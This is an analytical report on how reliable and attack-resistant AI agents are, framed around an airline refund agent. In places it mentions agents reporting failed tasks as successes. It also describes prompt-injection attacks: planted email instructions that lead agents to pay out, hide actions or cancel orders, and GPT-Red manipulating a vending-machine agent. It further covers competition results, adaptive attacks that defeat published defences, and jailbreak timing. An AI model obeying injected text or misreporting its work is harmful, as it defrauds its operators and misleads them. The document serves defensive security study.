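The researchers also tested agents with incomplete documentation, which might state that priorities run from 1 to 4 without stating which number is the highest priority. Agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. The failures with outdated experience are understandable. The user had explained the numbers in the first task, nothing in the documentation contradicted that explanation, and many people would have made the same mistake.

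The Princeton study may have found so little harm from renamed fields because its agents had never used the old format, and so had no outdated experience to mislead them. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) provides further evidence that old information can mislead. Agents given summaries from earlier versions of their tools often overlooked tools that were now available.

Suppose an airline's refund agent relies on a memory of past work and is always right until a tool changes, then right only 23% of the time until someone notices. Keeping the memory is still better on average than starting afresh, which succeeds 63% of the time, unless unnoticed changes affect nearly half of all requests. But the airline needs a 99.5% success rate before it can remove the clerk, so unnoticed changes can affect only about 0.65% of requests, or less than two and a half days' traffic a year. The agent would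 also report most of these failures as successes, so the airline might not discover the problem in time.

Agents recovered when they checked the stored result. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every time without prompting and nearly always corrected its mistakes. Telling all six models to check raised success with outdated experience and incomplete documentation from 23% to 69%, but they used more than three times as many model calls as agents with valid experience. None of the six models came from the GPT or Claude families, which might check more or less often. Telling agents only that the service had changed raised success from just 46% to 50%, even with complete documentation. In another test, the software automatically returned the stored record after each change, which raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake and did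 nothing to correct it.

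## How well do agents withstand deliberate attack?

Someone who wants to defraud an airline can search for a message that makes its refund agent fail, then send it repeatedly. Errors caused by an accidental change to a tool, by contrast, affect whichever requests happen to use that tool. The usual method of attack is prompt injection, such as an email containing a sentence that the agent treats as an instruction to pay.

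### Why prompt injection is possible

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the visitor's text apart so that the database never runs the text. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

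In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. The scaffold gives the refund agent the airline's instructions, the fare rules and the passenger's email as one stream of text, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.

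Developers can label the email as data, train the model to give priority to the airline's instructions, or add a filter that looks for attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but none rules it out as a parameterised query does. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing ever will. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into using its special privileges for them. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what they can achieve. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

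OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It has since reported large improvements, but it still recommends layered safeguards and real-time monitoring alongside better training.

A model reads instructions and outside content as a single stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them, so no one can guarantee that it will resist an attack. It could still resist nearly every attack that anyone tries, so its failure rate has to be measured by testing.

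### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen.

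Each scenario began with a user giving the agent an ordinary task. The participant controlled one piece of what the agent would read, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the actions, and a language model graded the replies.

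Participants succeeded in 8,648 attacks, about 3.2% of attempts, including at least one against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from an opening round. Participants found a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and on Opus 4.5 in 13.

Anthropic, whose model did well in the competition, also proposed it and advised on its design. However, participants saw the models only under random aliases, and most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160), so the large differences between models are probably real. These differences had little to do with general capability.

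The reported rates count only attacks that stay hidden, so they are lower than an airline would want to assume. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also met the conditions for the final reply. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. A fraudulent refund costs the airline the same whether or not the agent mentions it, so for Opus 4.5 the 1–3% range is more relevant than the 0.5% rate for hidden attacks.

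The competition also made attacks easier than they would usually be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch which tools the agent used. Real attackers would usually have to guess much of this. They would usually also have to get past the separate filters that many companies run in front of their models, which Gray Swan asked companies to turn off for the competition.

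Another difference made the participants' work harder. The agent could call several tools but had only one turn to respond to each attack, so participants couldn't build up to a request over a longer exchange. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which could have affected their results in either direction. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without it. But in Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) with safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and never without it, according to VentureBeat.

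Dziemian and colleagues' rates average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners, so they go too far in calling the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find attacks. In OpenAI's internal copy of the competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers broke it in 13%. The comparison may overstate GPT-Red's advantage if it made more attempts, but it suggests that the participants left many weaknesses undiscovered.

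### What a low rate means when attackers can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

At Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5%, an attacker has a 7% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, a 50% chance within 139 and a 99% chance within about 920. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the attacker has a 50% chance within eight attempts. An attacker who can send emails automatically could make 139 attempts in a few minutes.

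Real attempts aren't independent, however, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had divided their attempts equally among the 37 scenarios, about seven scenarios would have survived. In fact, 24 did. Unequal effort may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably very hard to break.

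Tests that allow repeated attempts show the same thing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, so the rate for one attempt is much higher than in the competition. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) working through a graphical interface without safeguards.

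| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |

A simple mixture of two kinds of scenario comes close to the results for Opus 4.5. Suppose each attack has a 7% chance of success in two thirds of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% after ten and 67% after 100. An airline would want to know which kind of scenario its refund desk resembles, because the average describes neither. An attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in the first kind and would never succeed in the second.

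Attackers also learn from their failures and reuse their successes, which makes later attempts more likely to work. One participant in the competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. Someone who already has such an attack can therefore expect a success rate closer to 50% than 0.5%.

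For each model in the competition, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This does not show that attempts were independent or had a constant chance of success, because the totals combine many people of different ability working on dozens of scenarios. The totals also include slightly altered copies of earlier successes, since the researchers removed only exact duplicates. Learning could have raised the success rate while harder targets lowered it, keeping the total growth nearly linear. For several models, successes did come faster for a while, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it.

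The near-linear growth shows that the attackers weren't running out of ideas. If each model had had only a few weaknesses that participants could find, successes would have become rarer as the competition went on. A model that was successfully attacked 25 times in 5,000 attempts is probably no safer against the next 5,000.

The airline loses much more if attackers can reuse a method that works than if they each have to find one. Suppose one in a thousand of its 500,000 yearly requests is an attack, and the agent can pay out at most $500 at a time. At a success rate of 0.5%, the airline loses $500 two or three times a year. If the attackers share a method that works half the time, it loses $125,000 a year, or 25 cents per request. A clerk's check costs $5 per request, so even this loss wouldn't justify bringing the clerk back. But one person with a script could send 10,000 such attacks in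 a day, and above about that many a year, the losses exceed the cost of checking every request.

A low success rate also does little to deter attackers when attempts are cheap. With a $500 payout and a 0.5% success rate, each attempt is worth $2.50 on average to the attacker, far more than an email costs. Cutting the rate to 0.05% would still leave each attempt worth 25 cents. The airline could do more to discourage attackers by accepting claims only from people with a paid booking, so that each attempt costs them money.

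### Defences that fail when attackers adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could study each defence and adapt to it. The published attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

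Some of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to help with something it has been trained to refuse. They ranged from extra instructions in the prompt to training on examples of attacks. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defences with automated searches and a contest with more than 500 participants. Two of the defences tried to keep the model's attention on the user's own request. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

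A fixed test can only show that a defence stops the attacks in the test. People wrote those attacks before the defence existed, usually to break older models, and a developer can adjust the defence until it blocks them all. Someone attacking the finished product adjusts the attack until it gets through. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the system will withstand a new attacker, though a poor score is good evidence that it is unsafe.

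The result of a fixed test also depends on which attacks it includes. In the reruns of the Gray Swan attacks, none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. A test made mostly of attacks developed on weak models will make any strong model look safe. An attacker can exploit the same pattern by developing an attack on a robust model and using it against the many agents built on weaker ones.

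Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost. A defence that fails in their tests might still make fraud too expensive to be worthwhile. They also tested each defence separately, while a company can combine several. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* supports combining them, having found in its review of the literature that no single defence protects every layer of an agent. But the company would still have to test its combination against people who know what it contains to find out how well it works.

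Testing how well agents withstand attack no longer depends entirely on people. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. One kind of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

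GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, a test that resembles an attack on a refund desk more closely than most. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The losses were small, but these were real actions by a working system. Because GPT-Red had practised on a copy, the agent's owners would have had few failed attempts to notice.

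### What developers report about newer models

The models in the competition are now several generations old, and companies have published much better results for their successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests that OpenAI ran with GPT-Red and tests based on attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results that Anthropic published in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and several rivals. Lower figures are better.

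| Model | Test | Attack success | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, per attempt | 3.77% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 16.5% | Anthropic |
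| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Anthropic |

OpenAI and Anthropic evidently didn't run the same test in the same way, since their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by seven percentage points. The fourfold gap between Astra and Opus 5 in the table is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more vulnerable Astra is. OpenAI used 1,810 selected attacks from the competitions of early 2026 and April 2026, and tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic may have used a different selection or different settings. Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better than Astra, since it did ten times better than Sol in Anthropic's test, while Astra did about three times better than Sol in OpenAI's. But that comparison rests on two separate tests, each published by a company with a commercial interest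 in the results.

Astra's 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 selected attacks succeeds, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the original competition is the share of all attempts that succeeded. For Opus 5, the Gray Swan rate is 0.2% for a single attempt and 2% for 15.

The results from OpenAI's own test need particular caution, because OpenAI trained its models with GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red's attacks to test them. Attacks on Astra succeeded about one eighteenth as often as attacks on Sol in that test, but only about one third as often with the Gray Swan attacks. The difference between the two tests was even clearer a generation earlier. OpenAI reported that Sol failed far less often than older models against GPT-Red, but in Anthropic's results Sol's Gray Swan score was almost the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5's (20.0% against 20.8%). Training against GPT-Red evidently improved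 Sol's resistance to that attacker more than its resistance to attacks in general. Astra's better Gray Swan score suggests that its training carried over more to other attacks.

OpenAI also reports direct and indirect attacks separately. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, while in an indirect one the instruction arrives in an email, web page or file. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rate is about 75 times higher, so a company that quoted only the direct rate would understate its agent's vulnerability to indirect attacks.

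Results depend heavily on the kind of work and the safeguards around the model, so a single headline rate for a model could fall anywhere in a wide range. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed. VentureBeat reports that through a graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. When Opus 4.8 worked in a browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

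Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios in Anthropic's tests, and The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have solved the problem of attacks on browser agents. The result is impressive, but the test may be too easy to measure further progress, because Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 browser scenarios in one configuration with safeguards. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of cases (at 95% confidence). Attackers who adapt to Opus 5 may also find methods that Anthropic's test didn't include.

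Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition every quarter with new scenarios, partly because fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests have to keep changing as attackers do. Gray Swan also gives each company the attacks that worked on its own models and on openly available ones. This helps companies fix weaknesses, but a later model may then have trained on attacks much like those in the benchmark. New attacks by people who can see how the current model responds are therefore a better test than the benchmark.

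An airline can't use any of these figures as the attack success rate for its own agent. To measure that rate, it would have to pay skilled attackers to test the complete system, with its real tools, filters and payment limits, and count every unauthorised payment, including any that the agent's reply doesn't reveal. When an attack works, the testers should repeat it many times, because a method that works half the time is far more dangerous than one that worked once by luck.

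## Do more capable models become more robust?

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are more capable than their predecessors and resist prompt injection better. If capability itself brings robustness, an airline worried about fraud could wait for better models before removing the clerk. But if robustness comes only from separate security work, the next model could write better replies and still pay the same fraudsters.

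*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that results from the board game Go cast doubt on the hope that models will become robust as they become more capable. The essay also describes the reasonable case for waiting for more capable models: many attacks exploit mistakes that a competent person wouldn't make, so a system that understood its job as well as a person does might be no easier to fool than a person.

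### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. It plays far better than any person when it searches ahead before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go AI. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it couldn't read the network's parameters. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

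The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo then lets the adversary surround and capture. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Searching further ahead only partly protected KataGo, and the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

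This was the researchers' second adversary. The first needed only 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. It beat KataGo playing without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule, the same training method produced the ring.

The researchers chose KataGo as a target because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack. It plays Go far better than people do, and its opponent can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone writing to a refund agent can send any text. KataGo had also trained against an opponent that was always trying to win. But that opponent was a copy of KataGo, so it probably had the same blind spots and never exploited them.

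Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the weakness.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the ring in training (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| More examples in training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
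| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo's developer had started using the first defence in December 2022, by beginning a small share of practice games from positions with a ring. The new versions held up well against the original adversary but lost to retrained ones. The adversary that won 91% of games did so without a ring, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where KataGo couldn't safely recapture. The developer added examples of this trick and of newer rings in February 2024, but another adversary still won most of its games against the May version.

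The researchers used the nine rounds to try to exhaust the possible attacks. After each round, the retrained KataGo nearly always beat the adversary it had trained against, but a new adversary could still find a ring that worked. People see little difference between the old rings and the new ones, and an expert can explain to a novice in a few words how to avoid them all. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

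The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Finding attacks during the nine rounds also took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Closing a known weakness therefore took relatively little computing, but the program stayed exploitable as long as one unknown weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues think training on a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually work.

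These results show that superhuman skill is not enough for robustness. They are weaker evidence about language models, partly because KataGo learns only from games. By contrast, a developer who discovers a new fraud can describe it to a refund agent in a sentence, and a more capable model may be better at recognising variations of it.

### Why learned systems are fragile

Researchers first studied this kind of fragility in image classifiers, where a change too small for people to notice can make a program label a dog as a cat. Their theories differ on whether a better or larger model should help.

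Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns in images that help predict the correct label. People don't perceive these patterns, and small changes to an image can reverse them. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a model for using them, and a more accurate model might even use more of them.

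*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the two main experiments behind this theory. In one, researchers altered images to fool a classifier, then trained a new classifier only on those images, labelled with the first classifier's wrong answers. A person would see mislabelled images, such as dogs labelled as cats, yet the new classifier did well on ordinary images. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about cats. In the other, the researchers removed the brittle patterns from the training images, which made classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. The theory also explains why one attack often works on several models, since separately trained models learn the same patterns.

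But people can often guess which wrong label a computer will give an altered image, so they must perceive some of these patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some altered images don't use such patterns and instead exploit a flaw in one model. The theory also fits Go poorly. KataGo's trouble with rings seems to come more from lacking a pattern that amateurs learn easily than from using one that people can't see.

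Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness can conflict. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical version of their example, which also works for refund claims. Let y be +1 for an honest claim and −1 for a fraudulent one, with both equally common. The agent has one strong clue, such as whether the booking record supports the claim, which equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak clues in the wording, each with a mean of 10y/√d and a standard deviation of 1.

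With 10,000 faint clues, each one averages only 0.1y, so it is almost useless on its own. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so an agent that relies on it is almost never wrong. A fraudster who can shift every faint clue by 0.2 moves that average from −0.1 to +0.1, which makes the agent wrong almost every time. The same shift can't reverse the strong clue, so an agent that uses only that clue is right 90% of the time with or without an attack.

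A more sophisticated rule cannot avoid the conflict, because a fraudulent claim with disguised wording and an unfavourable booking record looks exactly like one of the rare honest claims whose record is wrong. Any agent that accepts those honest claims must also accept the disguised fraud. If the attacker can disguise both honest and fraudulent claims, an agent with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 9% of the time under attack.

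The conflict arises only when no available clue is both highly accurate and hard to fake. An airline could sometimes add such a clue, for example by checking the claim against its flight data. Go has no such conflict in principle, because defending well against rings is part of playing well, but KataGo was still fragile. In image classification, robust methods have been less accurate on ordinary images, at least historically. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, one of the most robust methods of 2022 labelled 84% of ordinary test images correctly, while the most accurate program labelled 91% correctly.

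In a third theory, model size matters more. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that, under certain assumptions, a model needs about n parameters to fit n noisy training examples but about nd to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions in each example. In a smooth fit, small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. For a million examples with 1,000 dimensions each, a model would need about a million parameters to fit the data and about a billion to fit it smoothly.

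This suggests that some models are fragile because they are too small. But it gives only a minimum size, and a model above the minimum can still be fragile. Smoothness also protects only against small changes to the input, but a fraudster can add a whole paragraph to an email.

### Larger language models

Researchers can test whether size helps in practice by comparing models that differ in size but had similar training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using two families of language models that ranged from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. The attacks added a short string of text, usually meaningless, and the study counted only cases the model had got right before the attack.

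Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was more vulnerable than another one 50 times smaller. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation an attacker needs, also found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack, though the largest model in its size comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

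Adversarial training had a much larger effect. In this method, developers attack the model, add the successful attacks and their correct answers to its training data, and repeat. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and below 5% with more rounds. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, so the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues describe was not a serious obstacle here.

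Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, although each example required more computing. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the message to a point 90% of the way through. But when the text came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size. As in Go, the defence worked best on attacks similar to those in training.

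Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing attack and defence require. At every model size, if the defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computing used for attacks. If both sides keep doubling their computing, the attacker gains. However, larger models took more computing to attack, and the researchers think defenders could eventually win if this trend continues. The trend would have to hold for models far larger than those they tested.

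The attacker's advantage in this comparison is in how computing needs grow, but the starting amounts are more favourable to defenders. On the spam task, an attack on one message succeeded half the time using a millionth of the computing spent on the model's original training. After adversarial training that used ten times as much computing as that single attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. A company does this training once, while an attacker using this method has to repeat the computation for every message. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker finds a wording that works repeatedly.

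### More time to reason

Developers can also use more computing power when a model runs, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks. In one test, the model had to do arithmetic and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page into which an attacker had inserted instructions. As reasoning time increased, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero.

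Longer reasoning helped less when the rules were open to interpretation. An automated attacker that could rephrase requests for harmful information still succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned, often by finding a wording that the rules arguably allowed. OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without telling them which level they faced.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts needed for a success |
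|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the number of attempts, which is an improvement but only a small obstacle to anyone who can keep trying. For the refund agent, extra reasoning should help more with a rule such as "pay only if the airline cancelled the flight" than with "be generous in cases of hardship". Zaremba and colleagues also say that reasoning helps a model apply its rules only if it can already tell instructions from data, which is the distinction that prompt injection targets.

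*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in openly available models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000 increased the share of inserted instructions that the model QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. The researchers had told the model in its prompt to ignore such instructions. Longer reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

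They also found that longer reasoning can be dangerous if attackers can see it. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In their tests, one model's reasoning was free of the attacker's content about 90% of the time at the shortest length and less than 20% at the longest. That comparison exaggerates the danger for many agents, because a model can mention an inserted instruction in its reasoning without following it. But some agents use tools while they reason. If the refund agent can make payments while reasoning, a correct final answer doesn't undo a payment it has already made.

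*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) helps explain why results vary. It found that extra reasoning helped most when the model was already fairly robust, for example because it had trained on similar attacks. Model size didn't explain the differences. Reasoning may therefore add to the benefits of adversarial training but not replace it.

### Hours instead of minutes

The best evidence that commercial systems have become more robust comes from attempts to break them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute's experts took ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many harmful biology requests on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

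This is a large improvement in a short time, but it comes from only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's team of attackers, says one model took about five hours to break on biology and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The model was equally capable on both, so capability can't explain the difference. Davies also says recent models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours.

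The Institute has broken every system it has tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The drop from seven hours to six does not show that progress has stopped, because the subjects were different and the attackers have also improved. A system that takes as long to break in 2026 as an earlier one did may be considerably stronger.

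Even if an attack takes hours of expert work, that may be too little protection for a company whose attackers can reuse what they find. Suppose that defrauding the refund agent takes an expert as long as breaking these systems, and the expert's time is worth $100 an hour. A ten-minute attack costs about $17 and a seven-hour attack costs about $700. Two fraudulent refunds of $500 each would more than cover the seven-hour attack. The higher cost would discourage casual attackers, and it would protect the airline much more if the airline could detect the fraud after the first refund.

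### How much of the improvement comes from capability?

Data from an earlier Gray Swan competition suggest that capability explains little of the difference in robustness between models. The AI Security Institute compared models' resistance to attack with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies describes the relationship as slightly positive but far too weak to produce the 40-fold improvement, which he attributes to companies' deliberate investment in extra training and in separate programs that check for harmful exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak correlation in Gray Swan's later competition.

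A weak correlation doesn't prove that capability has little effect. The competitions covered leading models with a fairly narrow range of ability, which tends to hide any relationship, and a science test is a rough measure of the skills needed to recognise fraud. Companies also put different amounts of work into security, which could hide a benefit from capability or create the appearance of one. The comparisons by Howe and colleagues avoid much of this problem, and found that larger models were not reliably more robust without adversarial training.

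Recent commercial models fit the same explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as vulnerable to Gray Swan's attacks as GPT-5.5, although it is newer and more capable. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that every weakness it found in leading models was to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. Capability was therefore not the main obstacle, since the companies could have used those defences without waiting for better models.

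Capability therefore brings some robustness. Larger models resist some attacks better, learn more from each example of an attack, and can use extra reasoning to follow clear rules. But capability alone has not made models robust enough to keep up with attackers, who also benefit from more computing power and better models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. More capable agents are also likely to get access to more money and data, which makes a successful attack more valuable.

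It is less clear whether attackers can keep pace with companies that combine better models with sustained work on defence. The best-defended systems have become much harder to break, yet expert attackers still succeed within a working day. An airline that replaces its model with a more capable one should expect fewer ordinary mistakes, but it shouldn't raise the $500 payment limit until skilled attackers have tested the new agent.

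## Can a reliable system be built from unreliable models?

Engineers often build dependable systems from less dependable parts, for example by giving an aircraft several flight computers that can outvote a faulty one. An airline could likewise use a model that sometimes fails by running three copies of its refund agent on each request and paying only what at least two of them propose.

If each copy errs on 1% of requests and the errors are independent, the probability that two or more of the three copies err on the same request is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The vote would be wrong on about one request in 3,400, far less often than the one in 200 at which the airline can remove its clerk. The error rate would be even lower if the copies' wrong answers differed, because there would then be no majority and the request could go to a clerk.

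But suppose a tenth of each copy's errors are shared, so that all three go wrong in the same way on 0.1% of requests. The vote is then wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies the airline adds. Five copies would cut the errors from independent mistakes to below 0.001%, but wouldn't reduce the shared errors.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have the same parameters and differ only in the random choices they make as they run. Voting can remove errors caused by those choices, but not errors caused by something the model learned wrongly. If the agent mishandles every ticket split between two airlines, so will all its copies. Voting among copies of GPT-5 would not have helped on the METR tasks that it failed every time.

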